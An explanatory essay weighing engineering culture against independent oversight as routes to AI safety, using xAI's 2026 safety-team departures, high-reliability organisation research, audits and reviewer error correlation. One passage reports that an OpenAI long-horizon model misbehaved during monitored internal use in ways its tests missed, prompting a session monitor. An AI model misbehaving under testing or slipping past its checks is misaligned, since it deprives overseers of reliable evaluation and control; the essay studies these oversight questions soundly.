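# Engineering culture or independent oversight: two views of how AI development is made safe

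## The dispute over safety teams, and the terms used in it

Safety in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on who, inside or outside a company, makes sure that a model does no serious harm. One view is that the people who build the model should do this through their engineering habits and their decisions about what to ship, and that a separate safety department adds little. The other view is that builders need checks they do not control, such as independent reviewers, specialists with their own authority, or tests a model must pass before release. Older hazardous industries have faced the same question, and much of the evidence comes from them. In AI, the question matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, because a single fault in one can reach millions of users at once.

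### xAI in February 2026

The two views clashed in February 2026 at xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had just bought it. Within days two of xAI's co-founders left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, according to Nolan's Fortune report *X-odus* (2026). Six of the twelve founders had now gone, and Nolan found the exact reasons unclear. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) covered the meeting where he told the remaining staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" and that they would work in four divisions, covering the chatbot, coding, video and a project to run software companies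 with AI agents.

Two anonymous former employees gave a different account in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), a report for The Verge. One said xAI had let its safety team go, that little review of models remained beyond basic filters, and that safety there was "a dead org". The other spoke of "zero safety whatsoever". Field found no safety team on the organisation chart Musk had published.

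The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, posted some of these quotations on X, and Musk replied. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk wrote that safety is everyone's job, "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team and make the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz disputes all of this. The remark about the fake department is ambiguous, but the most natural reading is that such departments have no power and exist to reassure outsiders. Both of those claims could be false even if safety is everyone's job.

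Two anonymous former employees are weak evidence for the state of a whole company. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post drew on internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. They report that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. They also report that three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their exits in early December 2025, so the loss of leadership began earlier than the February headlines suggest. By February xAI was advertising for new safety staff, which is hard to reconcile with either the "dead org" description or the principle that nobody needs a safety team.

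Departures alone are weak evidence of how a company organises this work. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers also quit OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week. Musk and his critics disagree about how to make AI safe, but his reply did not rest on a belief that AI is harmless. By September 2026 he was calling its danger "very significant", in a podcast interview quoted in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026).

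### From training to release

Which methods could work depends on where in a model's development someone can intervene. A developer first commits computing power to a training run, which can last months for a frontier model. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with examples that people write or grade, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Whoever controls the computers can halt a run at any point, and a worrying test result from a checkpoint can be a reason to do so.

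Much of post-training looks like ordinary product work. For example, xAI initially told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing content, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that this rule had changed by the summer of 2025. If a reviewer first examines a model just before release, the model has already been trained on the results of such decisions.

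Staff usually start using a new model before customers do, sometimes as an agent, meaning that it has software tools and permission to carry out long tasks. Granting these permissions is a separate decision from releasing the model, because an agent with access to the company's systems can do damage before any release. Around the same time, employees test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. Many developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one triggers. With the model they publish a system card, which reports its tests and safeguards.

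Outsiders can take part at several of these points. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does as its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training, and Apollo Research will see some models before the public does.

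Executives then decide whether to release the model, release it with filters or to a few customers, send it back for more training, or hold it. Some companies have a committee for this and a board that can overrule it. One of Field's sources said people at xAI made many of these decisions in an all-company group chat that included Musk. The other said that for a long time engineers put changes into the product without any human review. After release, a company can still tighten filters or withdraw the model, unless it has published the weights, which it cannot take back. It can also raise the risk without training anything new, as xAI did in December 2025 when it built its image editor into X, giving the tool to everyone with an account.

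At every stage, people inside the company hold almost all the power to say no. An engineer can refuse to approve a change. A head of safety can object and, in some companies, block a release. The chief executive and the board can stop anything. An outside evaluator can normally only report its findings, and publish them if its agreement allows. Courts and regulators can compel a company to stop, but they tend to act after the harm has happened.

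### Four terms that are easy to confuse

*Safety culture* means the shared habits, priorities and willingness to speak up that shape how an organisation's staff handle risk in daily work. Outsiders can most easily look for willingness to speak up. If safety is everyone's job at a company, an engineer can raise an objection without being fired. One of Field's sources said of xAI that "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit in which a former engineer, Devin Kim, claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, after he had complained repeatedly about Grok's safety and before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. If a court upheld this allegation, it would count more directly against the claim that safety is everyone's job at xAI than the absence of a safety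 department does.

A *dedicated safety function* is a team inside a company whose main task is safety, whether or not it can stop a release. *Independent oversight* is review by people whose pay, careers and reporting line do not depend on the project under review. A *formal testing protocol* is a set of tests whose method, pass mark and consequences are written down before anyone knows the results. The consequences matter as much as the pass mark because without them a bad result only leads to negotiation over whether to release anyway.

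A company can have any of these without the others. A safety team that reports to the executive responsible for the launch date is a dedicated function without independence. Jimmy Ba's responsibility for both research and safety at xAI at least raises the question of whether the safety function there is independent. An outside reviewer may be fully independent but know too little. An auditor trained in financial controls can confirm that the right people signed a test report, yet be unable to tell whether the test would have revealed a model's real skill at hacking. Builders can also run a strict protocol on their own model, and mostly they do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that frontier companies carry out much of their own testing. Goodfire, by contrast, is an outside company, but its task at OpenAI is to help the researchers there find and fix faults, which doesn't require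 a pass mark.

### Degrees of independence

Independence is also a matter of degree. In rising order, a reviewer may be:

1. A colleague on the project, who knows the work best and shares the deadline.
2. A separate team in the same company. It has its own manager, but its members may hold the same shares as the builders and answer, a step or two up, to the same chief executive.
3. Internal audit, a unit that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks.
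4. An outside evaluator that the developer pays. The developer picks it, agrees its access and decides whether to hire it again.
5. An outside evaluator with funds from elsewhere, a foundation or a government for instance. It can afford to annoy the developer, though it still needs the developer's permission to see anything that is not public.
6. A regulator with legal powers, which can demand documents and impose penalties without the developer's consent.

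This order ranks reviewers only by how independent they are of the company they review. More independent reviewers tend to know less about the company's work. The colleague has read the code, while the regulator may not know which document to ask for. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which would make them embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company and have access to its internal systems and staff. The aim is to combine independence with knowledge. Legum doubts that anyone yet knows what such access would look like in practice.

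Reviewers also differ in power. A colleague who withholds approval can stop a change the same afternoon, while a grant-funded evaluator may only be able to publish its findings. The list therefore does not rank reviewers by how much safety they provide.

American developers' most recent agreement combines several of these degrees. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and that Musk was among the signatories. Business Standard describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to empower an internal team to check whether the monitoring and other controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator is then to assess the same controls. Finally, an independent board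 committee is to receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes the problems they uncover.

The internal team comes close to internal audit, if it actually reports to that committee. The external auditor probably belongs at the fourth degree, because the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government and so leaves each company to choose its own. The accord also sets no common test method and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. The sixth degree is missing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized one of the terms as "police yourselves".

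### Which claims conflict

Supporters of either view may be making a large claim or a modest one. The large claim for culture is that a company with good engineering habits and sound product decisions gains nothing worthwhile from a safety department or an outside reviewer. Musk's reply, taken literally, is a claim of this kind, at least about departments. The modest claim is that culture matters more than anything else a company can arrange. The large claim for oversight is that no developer is safe enough without outside checks, however good its engineers, and the modest claim is that such checks help.

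Some invented numbers make it easier to see which of these claims exclude each other. Suppose that at a careless company 20 of every 100 serious faults reach the public, that a good culture cuts this to 2, and that an outside check catches 1 of those 2. Suppose too that the public should tolerate no more than 1. Culture then prevents 18 faults and the check catches only 1, but the company fails the standard without the check. So culture can matter most while outside checks are still indispensable. If the public should tolerate 2, culture is enough, though the check still helps. But if the check and the builders have a shared blind spot, meaning that both miss the same faults for the same reason, the check catches neither of the 2 and doesn't help under any standard.

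The claims "culture is enough" and "outside checks are indispensable" directly contradict each other. If "enough" means that a check would add nothing, the first claim also contradicts the modest claim that checks help. The other pairs are compatible, but in much of the public argument, people offer evidence for one modest claim as if it refuted the other. The real dispute is over how many faults a good culture leaves behind, how many of those an outsider would find, and how many anyone should accept. The last is a question of values that no study can settle. The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that builders stay as careful as before when a check is added. Someone who thinks that engineers relax once a safety department exists will reject that assumption, and could hold that the check does net harm.

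Almost nobody denies that culture is necessary. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is using a strong form of outside enforcement by suing OpenAI, but even he blames an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, ITPro reports. Mowshowitz agrees with Musk that safety needs to be everyone's job, but writes on thezvi that the same is true of security, testing and legal compliance, and companies still give each of those to a dedicated team. His argument supports having specialists but doesn't settle whether they should be independent, since a company could follow it and still have its safety team report to the head of product.

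Musk's complaint that safety departments have no power also supports more than one conclusion. It is a reason to abolish them only if nobody can give them power, and a reader who accepts it could equally conclude that the safety team should have a veto. By signing the accord, he committed xAI, though not legally, to an internal team that checks its controls and to an outside auditor. That commitment is hard to reconcile with the claim that culture is enough, but it is consistent with the claim that culture matters most.

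## The argument that safety comes from engineering culture and product decisions

The case for leaving safety to the builders rests on six premises:

1. The people who build a system understand it best.
2. A separate safety department has no real power, or the builders work around it.
3. Once such a department exists, everyone else stops worrying about safety.
4. Real use reveals faults that no laboratory test finds.
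5. Unreliable products lose customers, so commercial interest favours safety.
6. Requirements from outside turn into box-ticking.

If these six premises all held in their strongest form, they would establish that culture is enough, but nobody defends all six. Musk's remark about fake departments concerns their lack of power. Dean Ball, who writes about technology policy, argues that separate departments lack influence, relieve everyone else of responsibility and come to focus on paperwork. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, compares AI safety to the slow improvement of jet engines and expects buyers to reject dangerous products. OpenAI has argued for learning from real use. Ball, LeCun and OpenAI also make concessions that Musk did not, and these limit what the argument can establish.

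### What builders know

LeCun argues that a critic can list ways for a machine to fail without knowing how to prevent any of them. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise". Ball argues in his essay *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* that safety work is often hard to separate from the rest of development. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it then helped make ChatGPT useful to a mass market.

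But people can know a system well and still judge it badly, because after a year's work on it they share the assumptions behind it. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive Manyika, LeCun says that unpublished work isn't research "because you can fool yourself". He has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy in company laboratories without anyone challenging or verifying them. He was talking about scientific claims, but "this model is safe to release" is also an empirical claim, and the people who make it usually want it to be true.

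A defender of the premise can answer that the peer reviewers LeCun wants are also builders, with the same skills, who work elsewhere. That is a good reason to choose reviewers who understand the engineering, but it doesn't require them to work for the company.

### Aircraft carriers and control rooms

The best evidence that working habits can keep a dangerous operation safe comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with very few serious accidents. A group founded by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began this research in 1984, according to a short history by the APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety foundation. They studied air traffic control, electricity grids and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

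*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers at sea. The ship had a steep hierarchy on paper, but its daily work was more flexible than the researchers had expected. Rochlin and colleagues write that flight operations on a large carrier are so complex that nobody on or off the ship can know every task. Knowledge therefore stays with the people who do each job, and they often have the authority too. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had the power and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong. During landings the crew talked constantly over several channels, so many people heard each setting and could notice a mistake.

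La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini saw something similar among air traffic controllers. In quiet periods, controllers followed rules and supervisors. When traffic built up, other controllers gathered round the busiest one to watch for conflicts between aircraft, and skill mattered more than rank.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations behave, later drew five habits from this and related research. The Academy of Management's *Want to improve hospitals?* lists them:

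- *Preoccupation with failure*: staff treat small faults as warnings of large ones.
- *Reluctance to simplify*: they distrust the first convenient explanation.
- *Sensitivity to operations*: managers know what is happening in the work at that moment.
- *Resilience*: staff practise recovering from errors as well as preventing them.
- *Deference to expertise*: in a crisis the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

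A company can adopt all of these habits without a safety department. An AI company could let any engineer halt a training run or a release, just as a sailor can stop flight operations.

The Navy's safety record did improve greatly. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites the Navy's own figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But only part of the improvement can be due to working habits, because over those decades the Navy also reduced its flying fleet and rebuilt its carriers with angled decks. It also set up a central aviation safety centre and wrote standard flight procedures, which look more like a dedicated safety function than an alternative to one.

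The research has other limits. The Berkeley group studied only organisations with good records, so it could not tell whether organisations with many accidents had the same habits. Roberts herself notes in *Organizing for Reliability* that the group studied units that were not necessarily typical of the larger organisations they belonged to. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. An AI company also differs from a carrier because it may replace its main product within months, while carrier crews practise the same landing thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly.

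These organisations had outside checks as well. The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey is part of the Navy, but it examines ships and does not answer to their captains. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, including those in which controllers made mistakes, and is independent of the agency that runs air traffic control. So the research can't show what culture achieves without outside checks.

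A supporter of the culture view can reply that inspectors visit badly run ships too, so inspection can't explain why some crews do better than others. This is fair, but it supports only the modest claim that culture makes a large difference among organisations that already face inspection.

Roberts's chapter repeats an army story in which an inspecting officer asked the purpose of one step in a gun drill. No one knew until a veteran of the First World War watched the drill and explained that the soldier performing that step was holding the horses. Roberts suspects that high-reliability organisations also keep such obsolete routines. The story comes from a folklorist and proves nothing, but it illustrates how a well-drilled crew can stop questioning a step that a visitor would question at once.

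### Departments that managers ignore

Ball published his essay in May 2024, days after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI moved at least some of the staff to other teams, and Ball thought this was probably healthy. He argues that a separate safety team acts as an internal watchdog, and that an "us vs. them" feeling grows between it and the engineers, who start to discount even its legitimate warnings. His main examples are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. In both cases, safety staff had raised concerns about the fault that later destroyed the shuttle, but managers did not act on them. Ball adds that all the accidents he cites had complex causes.

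The Superalignment team's history fits the premise that such departments lack power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power, but about six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received this, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about the culture as much as his team's position. If he was right, the builders' habits were not making up for the team's lack of power.

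The shuttle cases also support the opposite conclusion, that safety staff should have a veto. The safety staff found a danger that NASA might otherwise have missed, and NASA ignored their warning. Ball would instead make every team responsible for safety, so that engineers have no separate group to resent. But a safety specialist inside a product team usually answers to the manager responsible for the deadline, and can be overruled more quietly than a department can.

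Ball's conclusion is more modest than Musk's. He says it is better not to rely "solely" on a separate team and that "some centralized safety oversight is essential". He also admits that the Superalignment team did core research, so the contrast between watchdogs and working engineers doesn't quite fit that team. The team's closure is therefore weak evidence about whether watchdogs work.

### Leaving safety to someone else

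Ball also makes the more damaging charge that a safety department makes people outside it careless. He quotes the safety scientist Sidney Dekker, who holds that growing safety bureaucracies turn "an ethical responsibility for operational people" into accountability to an office. Ball points out that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team, because making AI smarter is part of the whole company's purpose, and he thinks safety should have the same status.

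This is the premise that would allow a check to do net harm. Take the invented company from the previous section, whose good culture lets 2 of every 100 serious faults through. Suppose its builders relax when a safety department opens and now let 4 through. The department must catch more than 2 of those 4 to do any good. The result therefore depends on how much people relax, which Ball does not measure.

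Other departments give some reason to doubt that the effect is large. A company with a finance department still expects its engineers to keep to a budget, and one with a security team still disciplines an engineer who publishes a password. One answer is that overspending and security breaches come to light fairly often, which keeps people alert, while serious safety failures are rare.

That answer also raises a problem for the culture view. David Manheim, a policy researcher who has written about safety culture in AI, observes that people pay more attention to a risk when they face it constantly or when failures hurt them personally. Most AI risks are rare, in the future or borne by strangers. He adds that AI developers take many of their norms from academic research, where few people consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed. Developers in these conditions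 may grow careless whether or not their company has a safety department.

### Learning from use

Customers will use a system in ways that the designers of its tests did not think of. OpenAI builds on this in its March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*. Under its approach, which it calls *iterative deployment*, the company releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and improves the safeguards before releasing the next one. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, the only way to prepare would be to treat weaker systems with exaggerated caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which yields lessons for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

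LeCun illustrates the same idea with jet engines. He told TIME that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. He has also written that nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make them reliable by continual refinement. His full comparison is more cautious than its short versions suggest, because it includes testing before anyone boards. His example of stupidity is a company that builds the first transatlantic jet and sends a thousand people across the ocean in it without testing it first. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died through trial and error in aviation. Aviation authorities also certify engines before airlines may use them, so outside checks are part of the jet engine's history too.

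*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives better evidence for the premise. OpenAI had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the training and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity.

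The episode shows that using a model can reveal faults that tests miss, although OpenAI was assessing its own work on a small sample. The users were OpenAI's own staff, and the company could cut off their access, so the episode supports releasing a model in stages more than it supports letting customers find the faults. OpenAI concluded that tests before release "remain essential".

Critics doubt that lessons from one model carry over to the next. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that OpenAI's new systems may differ greatly from its old ones. Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, objected that gradual release may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the company has dealt with them.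 Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI is improving exponentially, so a company that waits for visible harm will always respond too late.

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, made a different complaint. He took part in discussions about how to release GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. In its post, OpenAI attributes that caution to its old belief in a sudden leap. Brundage says the staged release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He worries that the post puts the burden of proof on anyone who urges caution and implies that the company should otherwise "just keep shipping".

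Leike, who takes extreme risks seriously and now leads a safety research team at Anthropic, defends gradual progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". He still works on safety full time, so he evidently doesn't expect the safeguards to improve without deliberate work.

The disagreement is mainly about how much each model differs from the last and how much harm a fault does the first time it appears. If a chatbot gives rude answers, the company can apologise and fix it. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first case may already be a catastrophe. OpenAI accepts this. It says some future models may carry unacceptable risks, in which case it may limit access to trusted users or release only the AI's outputs. It also calls lessons from earlier models "useful but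 not definitive". But someone has to decide which models need these restrictions before release, when there is no evidence from customers to help.

In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that almost none of the current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). He expects safe AI to need a different design, with goals and limits built in so that the system cannot produce an output that breaks them. This is still an engineering solution, but no company can reach it just by releasing and fixing its present models.

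### What customers will pay for

A company that sells a harmful product can expect to lose buyers. LeCun told TIME in early 2024 that building a drive to dominate into an AI would be "really stupid" and that "nobody would buy it anyway". In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he gives the example of email, which brought spam and scams, problems he thinks people then fixed.

Car brakes are a stronger example than email. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun recalls that within a few years of a breakthrough in image recognition, cars had automatic emergency brakes that used it. He credits these brakes with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. The study he cites dates from 2015, several years before the European Union required the brakes in new cars. Manufacturers had evidently begun to fit them before they had to, which shows that commercial interest can make products safer.

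Yet European legislators did make emergency brakes compulsory, with good reason. The brakes protect both the buyer and the people in the car ahead, who had no say in the purchase. Customers reward a company for preventing faults that they can see and that hurt them. They have much less reason to pay for preventing harm to others, such as the victims of a cyberattack that an AI model helped to plan. Some customers want the harmful product. The Washington Post describes commercial pressure working against caution at xAI, which loosened its limits on sexual material while trying to attract more users.

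A supporter can reply that harm to strangers also costs a company money, through lawsuits, lost reputation and business clients who leave. This is partly true, but lawsuits work only because courts, which are an outside check, can compel a company to pay. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, seem to accept a role for legal enforcement. In a passage in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, they compare AI safeguards to the measures that made driving safer, including better roads and the enforcement of seat-belt and traffic laws.

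### Box-ticking and audits

An inspector can check only what somebody has written down, so staff who want to pass will concentrate on that. A danger missing from the list then gets less attention than it would if there were no list. Ball thinks this contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In his account, safety teams in both cases concentrated on complying with regulations and policing employees' conduct at the expense of looking for new dangers. He expects the problem to be worse in complex systems, because a central team has so much to watch that it will eventually overlook some of it.

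Manheim agrees that culture comes first. He argues that where people don't care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, and companies avoid regulation or make it useless. His examples are fraudulent companies that undergo audits and carmakers that cheat on emissions tests. In his view, audits and standards help people who already care about safety to act on that concern.

Manheim's argument supports the claim that culture is necessary, but not the claim that it is enough. He wants to build up audits and similar tools, partly because routines can strengthen a culture. He also thinks audits may have some use even at careless companies, since they can make a lack of safety widely known.

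The emissions example supports that last point. Volkswagen's cars passed the official laboratory test because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it ran. Researchers at West Virginia University then measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found far higher levels, and regulators followed up the discrepancy. The company's culture and the official protocol had both failed, but outsiders still found the fault by measuring something the company had not prepared for. The example shows that an outside check can work even when the company doesn't want it to, but not that AI audits would work as well, because exhaust is much easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

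### Revising the rules as quickly as the products

Holden Karnofsky takes a position between the two views. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he accepts the builders' preference for releasing early and revising often, but applies it to the safety rules themselves.

Karnofsky starts by comparing AI with mature industries. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they focus on a limited set of events, those that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators measure a medicine's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and some concern systems that don't exist yet, so there is no record of how often those systems have helped someone make a weapon, for example. Karnofsky thinks good methods could take decades to develop, and he finds it unattractive to either halt AI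 until then or leave it without rules.

Karnofsky therefore favours *if-then commitments*, the promises in frontier safety frameworks that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. He thinks a company should publish them while they are still rough, try them and keep correcting them, as a software firm does with the first usable version of a product. Google DeepMind, for example, published its framework in early 2024 and described it as exploratory. Karnofsky asks critics to worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually answer them. He says policymakers should encourage this process and leave room for revision.

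Supporters of the culture view will recognise the method but may dislike the written thresholds, which they suspect will become a formality. Frequent revision partly addresses this, since a company can drop a threshold that no longer measures anything useful. People who want formal testing protocols will object that a pass mark loses much of its value if the company can change it when a model is about to fail. A company that loosens its framework every year is also revising it frequently, so outsiders need to know why each threshold changed. The company can publish its reasons, but if they rest on internal test results, only someone with access to those results can check them.

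## The argument that safety needs checks independent of the builders

Even when a company has good engineering habits, someone has to judge whether they are working. Supporters of independent checks give five reasons why the builders should not be the only judges. First, people who gain from a release tend to underestimate its risks. Second, people who know a system well stop noticing some of its faults. Third, it takes specialists to recognise certain hazards, such as biological weapons, and product teams rarely include such specialists. Fourth, much of the harm falls on people who are not the company's customers. Fifth, outsiders cannot observe a company's culture, so they need evidence they can verify. These reasons do not assume that builders are careless or dishonest, though the third is a better argument for hiring specialists than for independence.

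### Who gains from a release

A team that has worked on a model for a year wants to release it. Its members may hold shares whose value depends on the launch, and a delay hurts them immediately, while a disaster may never happen. This can affect their judgement even if nobody lies. For example, suppose a test catches a dangerous model four times in five. If the team expects the model to be safe, it may seem reasonable to treat a failure as a possible fluke and repeat the test. If they repeat it up to twice and accept the first pass, the dangerous model will get through about half the time.

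*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. Their safety teams come under pressure to examine less or to approve early. Dulac and colleagues give an example of such pressure at NASA. Before the loss of Columbia, shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down to a launch needed to complete the space station, while managers said that safety came first. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Dean Ball, the critic of separate safety departments, among its many authors, but cautions that a listed author need not agree with all of it.

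One objection is that builders also have much to lose, since a disaster could ruin their company and careers. Another is that outsiders have interests too. An evaluator wants the developer to hire it again, and Dulac and colleagues cite an account in which NASA contractors found it harder to report bad news when their firm could lose its main customer. A campaigner may benefit from alarm. A regulator may get more blame for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one.

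These objections show that no reviewer is neutral, and they count against assuming that any outsider will do. But a reviewer can still be useful as long as their interests differ from the builders'. For example, an evaluator whose fee and future work don't depend on the verdict has less reason to repeat a failed test until it passes.

### Faults that people stop noticing

Colleagues can work together quickly because they agree on what they need not discuss. In a 1978 passage quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*, the sociologist Barry Turner described organisations, in caricature, as coordinating by persuading decision makers to "agree they will all neglect the same kinds of considerations". If he was right, asking a diligent colleague to recheck the work may not help, because that colleague has learned to neglect the same things.

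Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, describe a "familiarity blind spot" in AI companies. Most internal testers are adult technical professionals, so they test for the failures that such people can imagine. A security researcher will recognise a manipulative message that a child would take for ordinary conversation. One of their examples is a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. They conclude that developers who evaluate themselves are "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". Their examples can't establish this, because a list of incidents contains only the faults that got through and doesn't show how many the internal testers caught.

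Familiarity with a system also has advantages. An outsider may spend weeks on a fault that the builders have already fixed, or miss one that takes a year's work to understand. A company can also get a fresh view by moving its own people between projects. But some outsiders evidently know enough to help. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. The builders might have found some of these problems later, so the example shows that outside checks can work, but not how much they add.

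### Reviewers who miss the same faults

A reviewer's value depends on which faults the reviewer misses, as well as how many. Suppose builders miss 10% of serious faults and reviewers miss 20%. If the misses are independent, reviewers also miss 20% of the faults that builders missed, so review cuts the share of serious faults that reach the public from 10% to 2%.

Now suppose that the two groups tend to miss the same faults. Correlation measures this tendency and is zero when the misses are independent. The chance that both miss a fault is the product of their separate chances, plus the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. For an event with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which comes to 0.3 for the builders and 0.4 for the reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is:

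0.10 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08

Now 8% of serious faults get past both groups. The reviewers still catch 80% of faults overall, but only 2 of every 10 that the builders miss. If a reviewer missed 60% of faults, but independently of the builders, only 6% would get past both. So even a very good reviewer adds little if they think like the builders.

Independence of pay and career doesn't guarantee this kind of statistical independence. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written this way fail independently. According to Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and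 each version went through a million tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem they had set. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent shared faults.

Sometimes a second checker repeats a mistake because the first checker has already suggested the answer. In hospitals, a second nurse often checks a dose before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks brought no significant fall in errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses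 in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking lowered the risk of omitted doses by 30%, but also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether a second check lowers error rates. To avoid the first nurse's influence, the second nurse could work from the original order before seeing the first nurse's result. Similarly, an AI evaluator could design its tests before reading the developer's.

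AI developers also use models to check other models, and researchers have measured how correlated the checkers' errors are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly more than in the invented example, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

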